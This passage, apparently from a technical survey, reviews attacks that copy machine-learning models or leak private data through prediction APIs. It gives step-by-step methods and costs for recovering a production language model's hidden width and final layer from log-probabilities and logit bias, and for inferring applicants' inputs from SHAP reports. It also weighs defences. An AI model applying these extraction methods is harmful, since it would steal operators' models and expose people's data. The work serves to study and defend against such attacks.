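An older attack by Lowd and Meek uses such searches, and Tramèr and colleagues compared it with equation solving on the same binary models. For models with more classes, where that attack doesn't work, they used adaptive retraining, in which the attacker trains a rough copy, queries the service on the inputs where the copy is least certain, and trains again. For neural networks, choosing inputs this way worked little better than picking them at random.

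| Model | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Binary logistic, average | 41 | 2,050 |
| Multiclass softmax, average | 260 | 26,000 |
| Digits, the largest softmax model | 650 | 65,000 |
| Small neural network, average | 5,410 | 108,200 |

Withholding scores made the attack require about 50 times as many queries for binary linear models and 100 times as many for multiclass ones. The neural-network row understates the difference, because copies made from scores had a fidelity above 99.9%, compared with 99.16% on test records for those made from labels. An attacker who accepts a slightly worse copy needs fewer queries. Adaptive retraining matched the binary models on more than 99% of inputs after 827 queries on average.

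The large multipliers apply to very small starting costs. At Amazon's 2016 price and speed, 65,000 label-only queries would have cost $6.50 and taken less than two hours. Returning labels alone protects a small model only if something else, such as a limit on query volume, makes it hard to send that many queries.

Copying a model can take far fewer queries than the model has parameters. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020) attacked image services from Microsoft, Face++, IBM, Google and Clarifai in *CloudLeak*. They started with a public network that already recognised general images and retrained only its last layers on the services' answers. They also chose pictures close to the boundaries between classes, where each answer is most informative. About 3,000 queries were enough to copy models with around 200 million parameters. All five services returned confidence scores, so the experiment does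 not establish how many queries the attack would need with labels only.

### Searching for inputs that fool the model

Scores also help an attacker who only wants to get one bad input through, not copy the model. Suppose a fraud filter gives a transaction a score of .90, and the fraudster could change any of ten details. With eleven queries, one for the original and one for each change, the fraudster learns that a smaller amount lowers the score to .84 while a different time of day lowers it only to .89. The fraudster keeps the change that lowers the score most and repeats the process until the score falls below .5.

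With labels alone, all eleven replies would probably be "fraud", and the fraudster would have learned almost nothing. A label-only search has to start from an input that the filter accepts and move it towards the one the fraudster wants, staying just on the accepted side of the boundary. Small test changes near the boundary show which way it runs, but each reply has only two possible values. HopSkipJump, an image attack that works this way, needed thousands of queries in the experiments by Sitawarin and colleagues.

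A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, far too many to test one at a time. Attackers who can see scores instead change many pixels at once in random directions and use the resulting scores to estimate which combination works best. Rounding the returned score hinders this a little, because the attacker can no longer see a change from .9012 to .9008. The attacker then has to try larger changes to the image, which a person is more likely to notice.

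Even if a service withholds scores, an attacker can copy the model first and search on the copy. One of the services that Yu and colleagues targeted was Clarifai's filter for offensive images, which Clarifai had trained itself. Someone with a good copy of such a filter can compute exactly how each pixel affects the copy's answer without sending any queries. Some pictures altered this way will fail against the real filter, so the attacker still has to test them there, but this takes only a few queries per picture. The choice between scores and labels therefore matters most when the attacker has too few queries to build a useful copy.

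### How log-probabilities exposed a final layer

A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary each time it writes one. Most of the network serves to condense the text so far into a list of h numbers, where h is the model's hidden width. The final layer, a matrix W with one row per token, turns this list, g, into a raw score (a logit) for each token:

z = W·g

In the smallest model of Meta's original LLaMA family, the matrix W turns 4,096 numbers into 32,000 logits. Every possible list of logits is a weighted sum of W's 4,096 columns, so the lists all lie in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions. In a toy model with three tokens, a width of one and W = (2, −1, 1), one prompt might produce the logits (4, −2, 2) and another (−6, 3, −3), but every list is a multiple of (2, −1, 1). Anyone who collects a few of these lists can work out that the width is one and find W, apart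 from its scale.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) applied the same reasoning to real models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues sent random prompts and collected the lists of logits until each new list was a combination of earlier ones. The number of independent lists is the hidden width. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, their estimate was off by one. The collected lists also determine the final layer, up to an unknown h-by-h matrix that mixes its columns. This ambiguity is unavoidable because mixing the columns of W and applying the inverse mix to g leaves the logits unchanged.

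Commercial interfaces did not return complete lists. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the top five tokens, but it also let clients add a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of chosen tokens. The attacker could use the bias to push any four tokens into the top five, next to the token that was already the most likely, and then compare them:

logit of token − logit of top token = log-probability of token − log-probability of top token − bias

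If the attacker adds a bias of 20 to a rare token, that token might have a log-probability of −0.1 while the usual top token has −14.1. The rare token's biased logit is then 14 above the top token's, so its unbiased logit is 6 below. Each query reveals four logits, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding only the width takes fewer queries, because the attacker needs the logits of only slightly more than h tokens.

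| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the attacks and confirmed that all five widths were correct. Carlini and colleagues chose not to extract the layer from the three newer models, and they deleted the attack data afterwards.

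Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. From nearly 6,000 lists, they got a raw estimate of 4,600 to 4,650 for the width of another version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, a power of two, and that faulty replies had inflated the estimate. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so this version may be about that size.

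Neither attack got any further into the network, and Carlini and colleagues found no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. The work matters because it combined two harmless-looking settings to extract precise information about a commercial language model's weights, which no earlier attack had done.

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack to them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. One suggested defence was to let a client use logit bias or log-probabilities but not both in the same request, which made the attack about ten times as expensive. An attacker who sees no scores can still raise a token's bias until the model chooses it, and the bias required reveals the token's logit. The best version took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available. Removing logit bias would stop all of these attacks,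 but developers use it to ban words and control the format of replies. A list of banned tokens would preserve part of that function and still block the attack.

### Hidden scores and visible text

Limiting replies to the top 20 tokens hides most of the list, but the hidden tokens may have little probability between them. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this on a small Qwen model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. With normal log-probabilities, a client can calculate the hidden tokens' total probability by subtracting the sum of the 20 visible probabilities from 1. This total averaged 17.6%, but the client does not know how it is divided among the more than 150,000 hidden tokens.

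If the service returns raw logits instead, the client doesn't know the total either. For V tokens, of which the client sees the top K, the largest possible hidden share is:

U = (V − K)·exp(τ) / (Z + (V − K)·exp(τ))

Here τ is the lowest visible logit and Z is the sum of exp(logit) over the visible tokens. The formula covers the extreme case where every hidden token also has a logit of τ. For the Qwen model, U averaged 90.8% with 20 visible tokens and was still 80.9% with 100. So raw logits for the top tokens reveal less than log-probabilities for the same tokens.

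Nie and colleagues also tested whether hiding scores prevents someone from copying a skill. They trained the Qwen model on school mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy on a test from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then tried to transfer the improvement to a fresh copy of the original model, using different kinds of output:

| What the attacker trained on | Accuracy of the copy | Share of the improvement recovered |
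|---|---|---|
| Top-token scores on mathematics prompts | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| Complete scores on mathematics prompts | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| 2,000 worked answers as text | 43.0% | 96.1% |

In the first two rows, the attacker saw how the model scored possible next tokens within existing prompts. In the third, the attacker saw the model's full solutions to problems, which were far more useful. A programming skill was easier to copy from scores, with about 45% recovered from either top-token or complete scores, but copying from text again worked best and matched the original model. These results come from one small model, and the attacker had the advantage of starting from the same base model. They still suggest that an operator who sells the text but hides log-probabilities is protecting the less valuable part. A client who can see only next-token scores can also generate the text by picking a token,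 appending it to the prompt and querying again.

### What the main interfaces return in late 2026

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) reports that most interfaces that return log-probabilities limit them to 20 tokens per position. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the current reference page for one of its main interfaces, gives the same limit and notes that a reply may contain fewer tokens than the client requested. The page still lists logit bias as a setting, with values from −100 to 100. Support for each setting depends on the model, especially among newer reasoning models. The page's examples use GPT-6.2 Astra but do not establish whether that model returns log-probabilities.

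In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users obtained log-probabilities from three slightly older models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The posted examples had reasoning turned off. Asking for more than one alternative token often caused a server error, though a later request for 20 alternatives succeeded on GPT-5.4 and failed on GPT-5.4 mini. Other models in the GPT-5 series rejected requests for log-probabilities with the message that they "are not supported with reasoning models".

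Google officially launched log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI on July 16, 2025. The reply can include them for the tokens the model chose and for the most likely candidates at each step. According to the documentation for LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, users can request 1 to 20 candidates. The feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer reported getting no log-probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.6 Flash on Vertex AI or AI Studio, Google's other developer platform. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, another developer found that Google's newer Interactions interface had no setting for them.

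These are users' reports, and those about Gemini predate Gemini 4. In these pages and threads, neither company has linked the gaps to extraction, so the gaps may be side effects of how reasoning models work or of unfinished software. Support changes from one model to the next, so an auditor should send a test request to the exact model and interface in use and repeat it after every upgrade.

### What honest users lose

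Customers most often use a score to set their own threshold. A label normally switches at .5, but a lender that loses much more on a default than it earns on a good loan may want to reject everyone above .2. If the service returns only labels, the operator has to let each customer choose a threshold and apply it on the server. An attacker who can change the threshold at will can find the score by bisection, so customers should be able to change it only occasionally.

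Two decimals are plenty for such a lender but too few for rare events. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a fraud team may need to distinguish a score of .0004 from one of .004, but both round to .00. The operator can instead give the team a rank or a risk band computed from the unrounded score. Five bands are enough to decide which payments to investigate first, and a band contains much less information than a precise score.

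Customers also need scores to check calibration, or whether the stated probabilities match actual outcomes. Among applicants with a score of about .20, roughly a fifth should default. If a third do, the model underestimates their risk and the lender is charging them too little. Customers can run this check with scores rounded to two decimals, but not with labels alone. An operator that returns only labels could run the check itself and publish the results, though customers would then have to trust the company whose model they are checking.

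Rounding hurts auditors more, because they look for small changes. If the same application scores .9241 in March and .9213 in April, somebody has changed the model or its preprocessing, and rounding to two decimals would hide this. For language models, Finlayson and colleagues propose a more detailed test that uses the low-dimensional space containing a model's scores. If the scores change but the space doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or part of the model. If the space changes too, the provider has changed the final layer by retraining or switching models. They consider this accountability worth the loss of secrecy. The case is strongest for customers who rely on a model staying the same, such as a lender whose regulator has approved the model. Token probabilities also let auditors measure how likely a model is to reproduce protected training text, which is their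 intended use in *Beyond Indistinguishability*.

Unreliable access to log-probabilities also causes problems for legitimate users. Google promotes them for confident classification, autocomplete and evaluating answers based on retrieved documents. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, a developer who had tried to use them for almost a year described how the feature kept appearing, moving between interfaces and disappearing. In an earlier thread, *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user of Gemini 1.5 hit a daily limit after three requests with log-probabilities, which is too few for an attack but also too few for most legitimate uses.

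An operator can vary the detail of its replies by client. Anonymous applicants on the lender's website need a decision and perhaps a risk band. The lender's own analysts need scores with enough digits to check calibration, and an auditor may need full precision for a fixed set of test records. The operator can tie each level of detail to an account with a contract and a quota, and make the least detailed reply the default. It has to apply the same rule to batch jobs, logs and debugging output, because an attacker needs only one route that still returns all sixteen digits.

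## Returning explanations with predictions

An explanation is extra output that shows why the model made a prediction, and it often contains more numbers than the prediction itself. It can reveal digits that rounding removed from the prediction. For example, a lender might round a score to 0.82 but also return, for every field on the form, an unrounded figure for how much that field raised or lowered the score.

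Cloud platforms, including Google's tabular service and SageMaker AI, commonly offer explanations. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) tested such tools in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure returned a figure for each input field, as did an IBM software package. Companies use these figures to find errors in their models and to tell people why a model turned them down. The figures can also help an outsider copy the model or reveal private facts about the person whose case they explain.

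### Four explanations of one decision

The two-input loan model from the previous section has weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.5. For an applicant whose inputs are both 1, it returns a score of 0.8176 and the label "high risk". Four common methods would explain this decision as follows:

| Method | Output for this applicant | What a client can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.298 and −0.149 | How steeply the score rises or falls with each input |
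| SHAP | 0.371 and −0.176 | How far each input moved the score from that of a reference applicant |
| LIME | A weight for each input, or for a range of its values | Roughly how the model behaves near this applicant, and where the ranges begin and end |
| Counterfactual | Inputs of 0.4 and 1.3 | A nearby applicant whom the model would label "low risk" |

A gradient is a list of slopes. For image models, software often displays it as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that affect the score most.

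SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The reference applicant here has two inputs, both 0, and a score of 0.6225. Changing the first input from 0 to 1 raises the score by 0.302 if the second input is 0, and by 0.440 if the second is 1. The first input's SHAP value is the average of these two increases, 0.371. With many inputs there are too many combinations to try, so most services estimate the average from a sample of them.

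SHAP values add up to the difference between the two applicants' scores. In the example, they sum to 0.371 − 0.176 = 0.195, which matches the score difference, 0.8176 − 0.6225. A client who receives unrounded SHAP values can therefore add them up to get the unrounded score, apart from a constant that is the same in every reply. An operator who rounds or withholds scores has to do the same with SHAP values.

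LIME makes many slightly changed copies of the applicant's record, gets the model's score for each, and fits a simple linear model that gives the closest copies the most weight. By default it sorts each numeric field into ranges, whose endpoints are called bin edges, so a client might learn that an income between 30,000 and 45,000 raises the risk.

A counterfactual shows what would have to change for the applicant to get a different answer. The one in the table is the closest possible, but real ones are often less helpful. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) gives an example from census data about a 33-year-old professional who a model predicts will earn no more than $50,000. She would get the other prediction if she earned a doctorate, made a capital gain of $33,703 and worked 39 hours a week instead of 40.

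(A language model's written reasoning is another kind of explanation, which the next section covers.)

### When the law requires reasons

Some operators can't switch explanations off. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected credit applicant to a statement of the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to name the main factors rather than just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The official commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

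Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved when a company makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means. In February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula alone is not enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual. A company that wants to protect trade secrets has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

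The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems for scoring individuals' credit. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) mentions Article 13 of the act as one source of pressure for transparency, but that article mainly concerns what a system's supplier tells the companies that use it. Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems, so operators have to check which ones currently apply.

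Only people about whom a company has made a decision have these rights, so a lender can give reasons once for each real application and refuse them for test queries. It also doesn't have to give applicants gradients or sixteen-digit SHAP values.

### Copying a model from gradients

For a logistic regression, the gradient of the score p is the list of weights w multiplied by a single number:

gradient = p(1 − p)·w

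In the example, p(1 − p) is 0.8176 × 0.1824 = 0.1491. Dividing the gradient by this number gives the weights, 2 and −1. The logit of the score is 1.5, and the weights contribute 2 − 1 = 1, so the constant is 0.5. The attacker has recovered the whole model from one reply, whereas the attack on scores alone needed three. The difference grows with the number of inputs. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, point out that recovering a similar model for images of 784 pixels takes one query with a gradient and 784 without. Even if the service withholds the score, the gradient reveals the ratios between the weights.

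Milli and colleagues also proved a result for neural networks with one hidden layer of h units:

f(x) = w₁·max(a₁·x, 0) + … + w_h·max(a_h·x, 0)

Each unit is off in one half of the input space and on in the other. While it is on, it adds a fixed list of numbers, its weight w times its list a, to the gradient. The gradient therefore changes only when the input crosses a boundary where a unit switches on or off, and it changes by exactly that unit's contribution.

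The network f(x) = 3·max(x₁, 0) − 2·max(x₂, 0) has two units. Along a straight line from the input (−1, −2) to (2, 1), its gradient is (0, 0) at first, changes to (3, 0) when x₁ becomes positive, and changes to (3, −2) when x₂ does. The two jumps, (3, 0) and (0, −2), are the contributions of the two units. An attacker can find the jumps with the same halving search that locates a threshold in a tree. The attacker doesn't know which side of each boundary the unit is on, so each contribution might have the wrong sign, but the attacker can determine the signs from a further set of ordinary predictions.

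With high probability, this recovers a network that gives the same output for every input, using on the order of h log h queries however many inputs the network has. With predictions alone, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to h times the number of inputs. The proof assumes exact gradients and a single hidden layer. It also assumes that no hidden unit's weights are a linear combination of the others', which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs.

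For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained copies to match both the gradients and the predictions of the original. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only predictions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the same kind of network took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000 prediction-only queries. The advantage shrank to a factor of about ten for two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18. Gradients helped very little when the attacker used a ResNet-18 network to copy VGG11.

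A gradient for an MNIST image contains 784 numbers, which helps explain the gap between 10 and 1,000 queries. A client who receives precise scores can also estimate a gradient without any explanation, by changing one input value at a time and watching the score. This takes 785 queries for an MNIST image. Gradients therefore save an attacker many queries, but they don't reveal anything the attacker couldn't have estimated if the service already returns precise scores. They reveal much more if the service otherwise returns only labels.

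Milli and colleagues called the service they studied hypothetical, and an operator has little reason to offer it to outside clients. A loan applicant can't do much with a list of slopes, and a data scientist who needs them probably works for the model's owner.

### Copying a model from counterfactuals

A single exact counterfactual can also be enough to copy a linear model's decisions. In the example, the counterfactual lowered the applicant's first input from 1 to 0.4 and raised the second from 1 to 1.3, changes of −0.6 and 0.3. The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at right angles, so the weights are in the same ratio as these changes, 2 to −1. The counterfactual lies on the boundary, where the total is zero, so 2 × 0.4 − 1.3 + b = 0 and b is 0.5. The client now knows the line between "high risk" and "low risk" without having seen a score. This works only if the service returns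 the closest counterfactual by straight-line distance, without rounding it or holding any field fixed.

Aïvodji and colleagues tested a less exact but more realistic attack. They trained small neural networks on three public data sets, about income, reoffending and credit-card default. For each query, the attacker received a label and a counterfactual, which came from a common program called DiCE, and then trained a copy on both. Each query therefore supplied an example from each side of the boundary. The table gives the copy's fidelity on the Adult census data when the attacker did not know the network's architecture:

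| What the attacker knew about the training data | 100 queries | 250 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had similar records | 89.3% | 92.4% | 93.6% | 94.7% |
| Only how common each value of each field was | 86.2% | 90.0% | 92.1% | 93.0% |
| Nothing | 82.0% | 84.3% | 85.8% | 85.8% |

Fidelity rose further when the service returned several different counterfactuals for each query. Honest applicants would also like to receive several, since some suggestions are easier to follow than others.

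For comparison, a copy that Aïvodji and colleagues trained on 8,059 predictions without counterfactuals had a fidelity of only 81.3%. This comparison probably overstates how much the counterfactuals helped. About 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, and the comparison copy was right about actual incomes 76.06% of the time, so it may have given the same answer for nearly everyone. The credit-card results have the same problem, since the comparison copy's accuracy of 77.86% is almost exactly the share of customers who didn't default. Counterfactuals automatically give the attacker equal numbers of both classes. An attacker without them could also balance the classes, by choosing queries or giving more weight to the rarer label, and might then do much better than the comparison copies did.

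Khouna and colleagues showed that a more powerful kind of counterfactual service lets an attacker copy a decision tree exactly. Their tree-reconstruction attack starts with the whole range of possible inputs and asks for the closest counterfactual to its centre. In their example, inputs have two features, each running from 0 to 1, and the closest counterfactual to (0.5, 0.5) is (0.5, 0.4). The tree must therefore have a threshold at 0.4 for the second feature. The attacker splits the square at that value and repeats the procedure in each part. A part is finished when it contains no counterfactual, because every input in it then has the same label.

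The attack copied every tree exactly, with orders of magnitude fewer queries than the complete-query attack by Tramèr and colleagues. It also copied random forests exactly, though BigML had argued in 2016 that an attacker could copy such models only approximately. The forest tests all used the reoffending data, which has five input fields, three of them binary. The number of queries can grow very quickly with more fields and thresholds. Khouna and colleagues' formula gives a worst case of 322,101 queries for a model with ten thresholds on each of five fields.

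The attack also assumes that, for any region the attacker chooses, the service will return the closest counterfactual inside that region or confirm that there is none. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that deployed services rarely do this. However, an operator could accidentally come close by offering a "what could I change?" tool that lets applicants set a permitted range for every field and always finds the best answer.

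Making the counterfactuals less exact would stop this attack, but not necessarily the simpler one. When Khouna and colleagues repeated Aïvodji and colleagues' attack, using tree models as the targets, DiCE's approximate counterfactuals produced better copies than the closest counterfactuals did, apparently because DiCE's were more varied.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

As the weak comparison on the Adult data illustrates, an attack that uses explanations may succeed for reasons other than the explanations: its training method, its choice of queries or the attacker's own data. *SoK*, a review of 25 studies (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), proposes comparing the same attacker with and without the explanation while keeping everything else the same.

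added leakage = success with predictions and explanations − success with predictions only

Success could mean, for example, fidelity after 1,000 queries or the share of training records the attacker identifies at a fixed false-alarm rate. Both attackers need the same data, number of queries and method of training a copy. Oksuz and colleagues also warn that "one query" can mean very different things, because a single LIME or SHAP request may make the server run the model many times.

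Magara and colleagues applied this kind of test to Autolycus, an earlier attack by the three researchers who wrote the review. The attacker starts with a few records of each class, requests a LIME or SHAP explanation for one, changes the fields that the explanation ranks highest, queries the model with the changed records, and repeats. LIME's bin edges also give the attacker specific values to try. Finally, the attacker trains a copy of the model on all the labelled records.

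The study covered six data sets and five types of model: logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests. To measure the value of the rankings, Magara and colleagues replaced the top-ranked fields with randomly chosen ones. Compared with random fields, the SHAP ranking lowered fidelity by an average of 0.16 percentage points across the 30 combinations of data set and model, and the LIME ranking lowered it by 0.64. Both results are consistent with no effect. SHAP rankings helped with some models, including a gain of 9.8 points for a decision tree that classifies mushrooms, but hurt about as much with others.

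Bin edges were more useful, raising fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by as much as 41 points on a crop data set where every field is a number. But LIME's default edges contain no information about the model. They are the quartiles of the explainer's background data, so anyone with similar data can calculate them. Among the 12 combinations where edges had clearly helped, edges from the attacker's own data worked as well as the service's, and slightly better on average. For two of the crop models, one record per class was enough to calculate useful edges.

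Magara and colleagues then built an attack called Cutpurse, which never requests an explanation. It calculates its own edges, spreads its queries more widely, and searches between records with different labels for the point where the label changes. The table gives the fidelity of the copies:

| Model under attack | No explanation, no edges | Service's ranking only | Service's ranking and edges | Attacker's own edges, no explanation | Cutpurse |
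|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, logistic regression | 38.9% | 39.5% | 80.4% | 82.3% | 91.6% |
| Crops, decision tree | 40.0% | 39.7% | 77.6% | 77.9% | 89.9% |
| Nursery-school applications, nearest neighbours | 69.0% | 80.5% | 81.5% | 76.5% | 71.0% |
| Average of all 30 | 68.8% | 69.6% | 76.3% | 76.8% | 80.1% |

Withholding bin edges lowers Autolycus's fidelity on the crop tree from 77.6% to 39.7%, but Cutpurse reaches 89.9% on the same tree. An operator who tested only Autolycus would therefore overestimate the protection. On the four data sets with numeric fields, Cutpurse beat Autolycus by an average of 16.3 points when Autolycus lacked the edges and 7.0 points when it had them.

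These results apply to default LIME and SHAP settings on fairly simple models of tabular data. The attacker knew the model type, received class probabilities and had some records of the right kind. With records from only 6 of the 17 crops, or 4 of the 10 classes in another data set, the attacker's own edges still helped, but the service's edges were better by 5.4 points on average. Cutpurse was also worse than Autolycus on the two data sets without numeric fields. The study did not test neural networks, gradients or counterfactuals, so it doesn't contradict the results for those.

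An attacker could have copied some of these models using the probabilities alone. A standard softmax model with the crop data's 7 fields and 17 classes has 136 unknowns. With unrounded probabilities, the equation-solving attack from the previous section would need about that many queries to copy the model almost perfectly, while Cutpurse reached 91.6% with a budget of 1,000 queries. An operator who returns precise scores from such a model therefore gains little secrecy by withholding the explanation.

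### Recovering an applicant's data from a report

Explanations can also harm the person the decision is about. Suppose a lender's report lists a SHAP value for each field but leaves out the actual figures for the applicant's income and debts. The lender may consider the report harmless and send it to a contractor who checks the model for bias, or the applicant may post it online to complain.

In the simplest case, a field's SHAP value rises steadily with the field itself. An attacker submits an invented application with an income of 40,000 and gets a SHAP value of 0.10 for income, then submits one with 60,000 and gets 0.20. If another person's report shows 0.15, their income is probably about 50,000. Real models are less regular, and income's SHAP value also depends on the other fields, so the attacker needs more queries and gets a less certain answer.

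Luo and colleagues developed two attacks of this kind. In the first, the attacker needs records similar to the victim's, gets SHAP values for them, and trains a small neural network to infer the inputs from the values. The second attack needs no such records. The attacker sends random inputs, looks for those whose SHAP values are close to the victim's, and estimates a field only when the matching inputs have similar values for that field.

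They tested both attacks on models they had trained themselves, using Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and IBM's package on their own machine. With 100 queries, the first attack's estimates were off by about 10% of a field's range on average. The second recovered at least 30% of the fields, with an average error of 14%. With 1,000 queries to Google's service, the second attack produced estimates for 80% of the fields of a neural network trained on credit-card data, compared with 69% on Microsoft's and 64% on IBM's. For boosted trees trained on the same data, it produced estimates for between 34% and 45% of the fields.

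These percentages count all the fields the attack estimated, not just those it got exactly right. An error of 10% is too large to reveal an exact salary, but it can easily separate a low income from a high one. The attacks worked best on the fields that most influenced the model's predictions. In a credit decision, these are likely the ones an applicant most wants to keep private.

The explanation method made a big difference. On the Adult data, the first attack's average error was 7.7% of a field's range with SHAP values and 18.8% with LIME. Guessing from typical records gave an error of 19.3%, so LIME revealed almost nothing to this attack. However, Luo and colleagues designed the attack for SHAP, and one designed for LIME might do better.

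Leaving a sensitive field out of the model doesn't fully prevent explanations from revealing it. Oksuz and colleagues describe work by Duddu and Boutet, who inferred attributes such as race and sex from explanations even when the model had never received them. The explanations still contained information about the missing attributes because other fields correlated with them.

### Was this person in the training data?

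In a membership-inference attack, the attacker already has someone's record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. If the model predicts defaults among people in a debt-relief programme, confirming that it was would reveal that the person had been in the programme. Explanations can help the attacker because models often behave differently on records they were trained on. For example, the gradient may be unusually small at such a record, or the nearest counterfactual unusually far away.

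The results vary a lot. Oksuz and colleagues report that an attack by Pawelczyk and colleagues used the distance to a counterfactual to identify 5.13% of the training records in a data set about home-equity loans, while wrongly flagging 1% of other records. At that error rate, guessing would have identified 1% of the training records. In several tests on two other data sets, the same method did little better than guessing. In Ezzeddine and colleagues' study of brain-wave recordings, adding counterfactuals raised an attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%.

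Liu and colleagues obtained stronger results on images by hiding the pixels that an explanation ranked as most or least important and measuring how the model's confidence changed. They identified between 2.2% and 3.7% of the training images with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A version that chose the pixels without an explanation also did much better than older attacks, so part of the improvement came from sending many queries about each image.

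An attack's average accuracy can hide serious harm to a few people. An attack that identifies 1% of the training records with near certainty and guesses the rest has an average accuracy close to 50%, but the people in that 1% have lost their privacy. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many training records an attack identifies at a very low false-alarm rate.

### How well the defences work

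In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested the most promising changes to the explanations. They first developed a stronger membership-inference attack on 15 explanation methods, then tried to weaken it by clipping extreme values, masking parts of the explanation and adding noise. These changes reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. This is a good trade-off, but all the models classified images, so an operator with a loan model would have to repeat the test. The results also don't show whether the same changes would prevent model copying or hide an applicant's income.

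Noise added to explanations can work against one attack but fail against another. Oksuz and colleagues cite a test in which perturbing the explanations lowered the accuracy of copied image models by at most 0.65 percentage points. A client may be able to average out random noise by sending the same query many times. The service can prevent this by always returning the same explanation for the same record, but an attacker could still try slightly different records.

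Protecting the confidence scores doesn't protect the explanations. The MemGuard defence adds noise to the scores to confuse membership inference, but it leaves the explanations unprotected. Liu and colleagues' attack therefore still worked well against it, with results of 0.872 to 0.885 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Protecting only the explanations likewise leaves the scores exposed, so an operator has to test the complete reply.

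Differential privacy adds measured randomness so that the result hardly depends on any single record. If a lender trains its model this way, explanations computed from the model alone give the people in the training data the same protection. But settings strong enough to reduce leakage can make the predictions and explanations much worse. The method also doesn't stop anyone from copying the model or protect applicants whose records weren't in the training data.

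Ezzeddine and colleagues applied differential privacy to the counterfactuals instead. According to Oksuz and colleagues, this reduced the success of a copying attack to roughly that of an attacker without counterfactuals, while the counterfactuals kept some of their value to users. The result is promising for operators who have to offer counterfactuals, but it comes from a single study of neural networks on tabular data.

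None of the defences that Luo and colleagues tried gave applicants much protection. Limiting each SHAP value to 5, 10 or 20 levels weakened the second attack but barely affected the first. Dropout, a training technique that reduces overfitting, generally made the attacks more accurate because it smoothed the model. Returning SHAP values for only a few fields limited how many inputs the attacker could recover, but the estimates for those fields were just as accurate. Differential privacy would make the explanations useless, because it would require different applicants' explanations to look nearly the same.

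A public loan service would probably do best to compute SHAP values internally and tell a rejected applicant only the three or four main reasons, in words chosen from a fixed list. This fits what US credit law requires, and the Cutpurse results suggest that a ranking without numbers seldom helps anyone copy the model. Most applicants would lose little, since end users find feature-based explanations hard to understand, according to *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025).

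If applicants need to know what would change the decision, the lender can give one counterfactual for each real application, rounded to convenient amounts. It should round to the side of the threshold where the loan is approved, so that an applicant told to borrow 8,000 instead of 10,000 would have got the loan at the time of the decision. Rounding hides the exact threshold, and requiring a real application for each explanation makes it slow to collect a thousand of them. This is less convenient for applicants who want to compare several options.

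Anyone who obtains a stored SHAP report may be able to estimate the inputs behind it, even if the prediction interface no longer returns explanations. The lender should therefore encrypt these reports, limit who can read them and delete them on the same schedule as the application forms.

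## Checking conversation history and withholding reasoning in language-model services

When an applicant chats with a lender's AI assistant, the model usually keeps no record of the conversation between messages. With each new message, the lender's software resends the system prompt (the lender's standing instructions), descriptions of the tools the model may call, and all of the applicant's messages and the model's replies. The model continues from that text.

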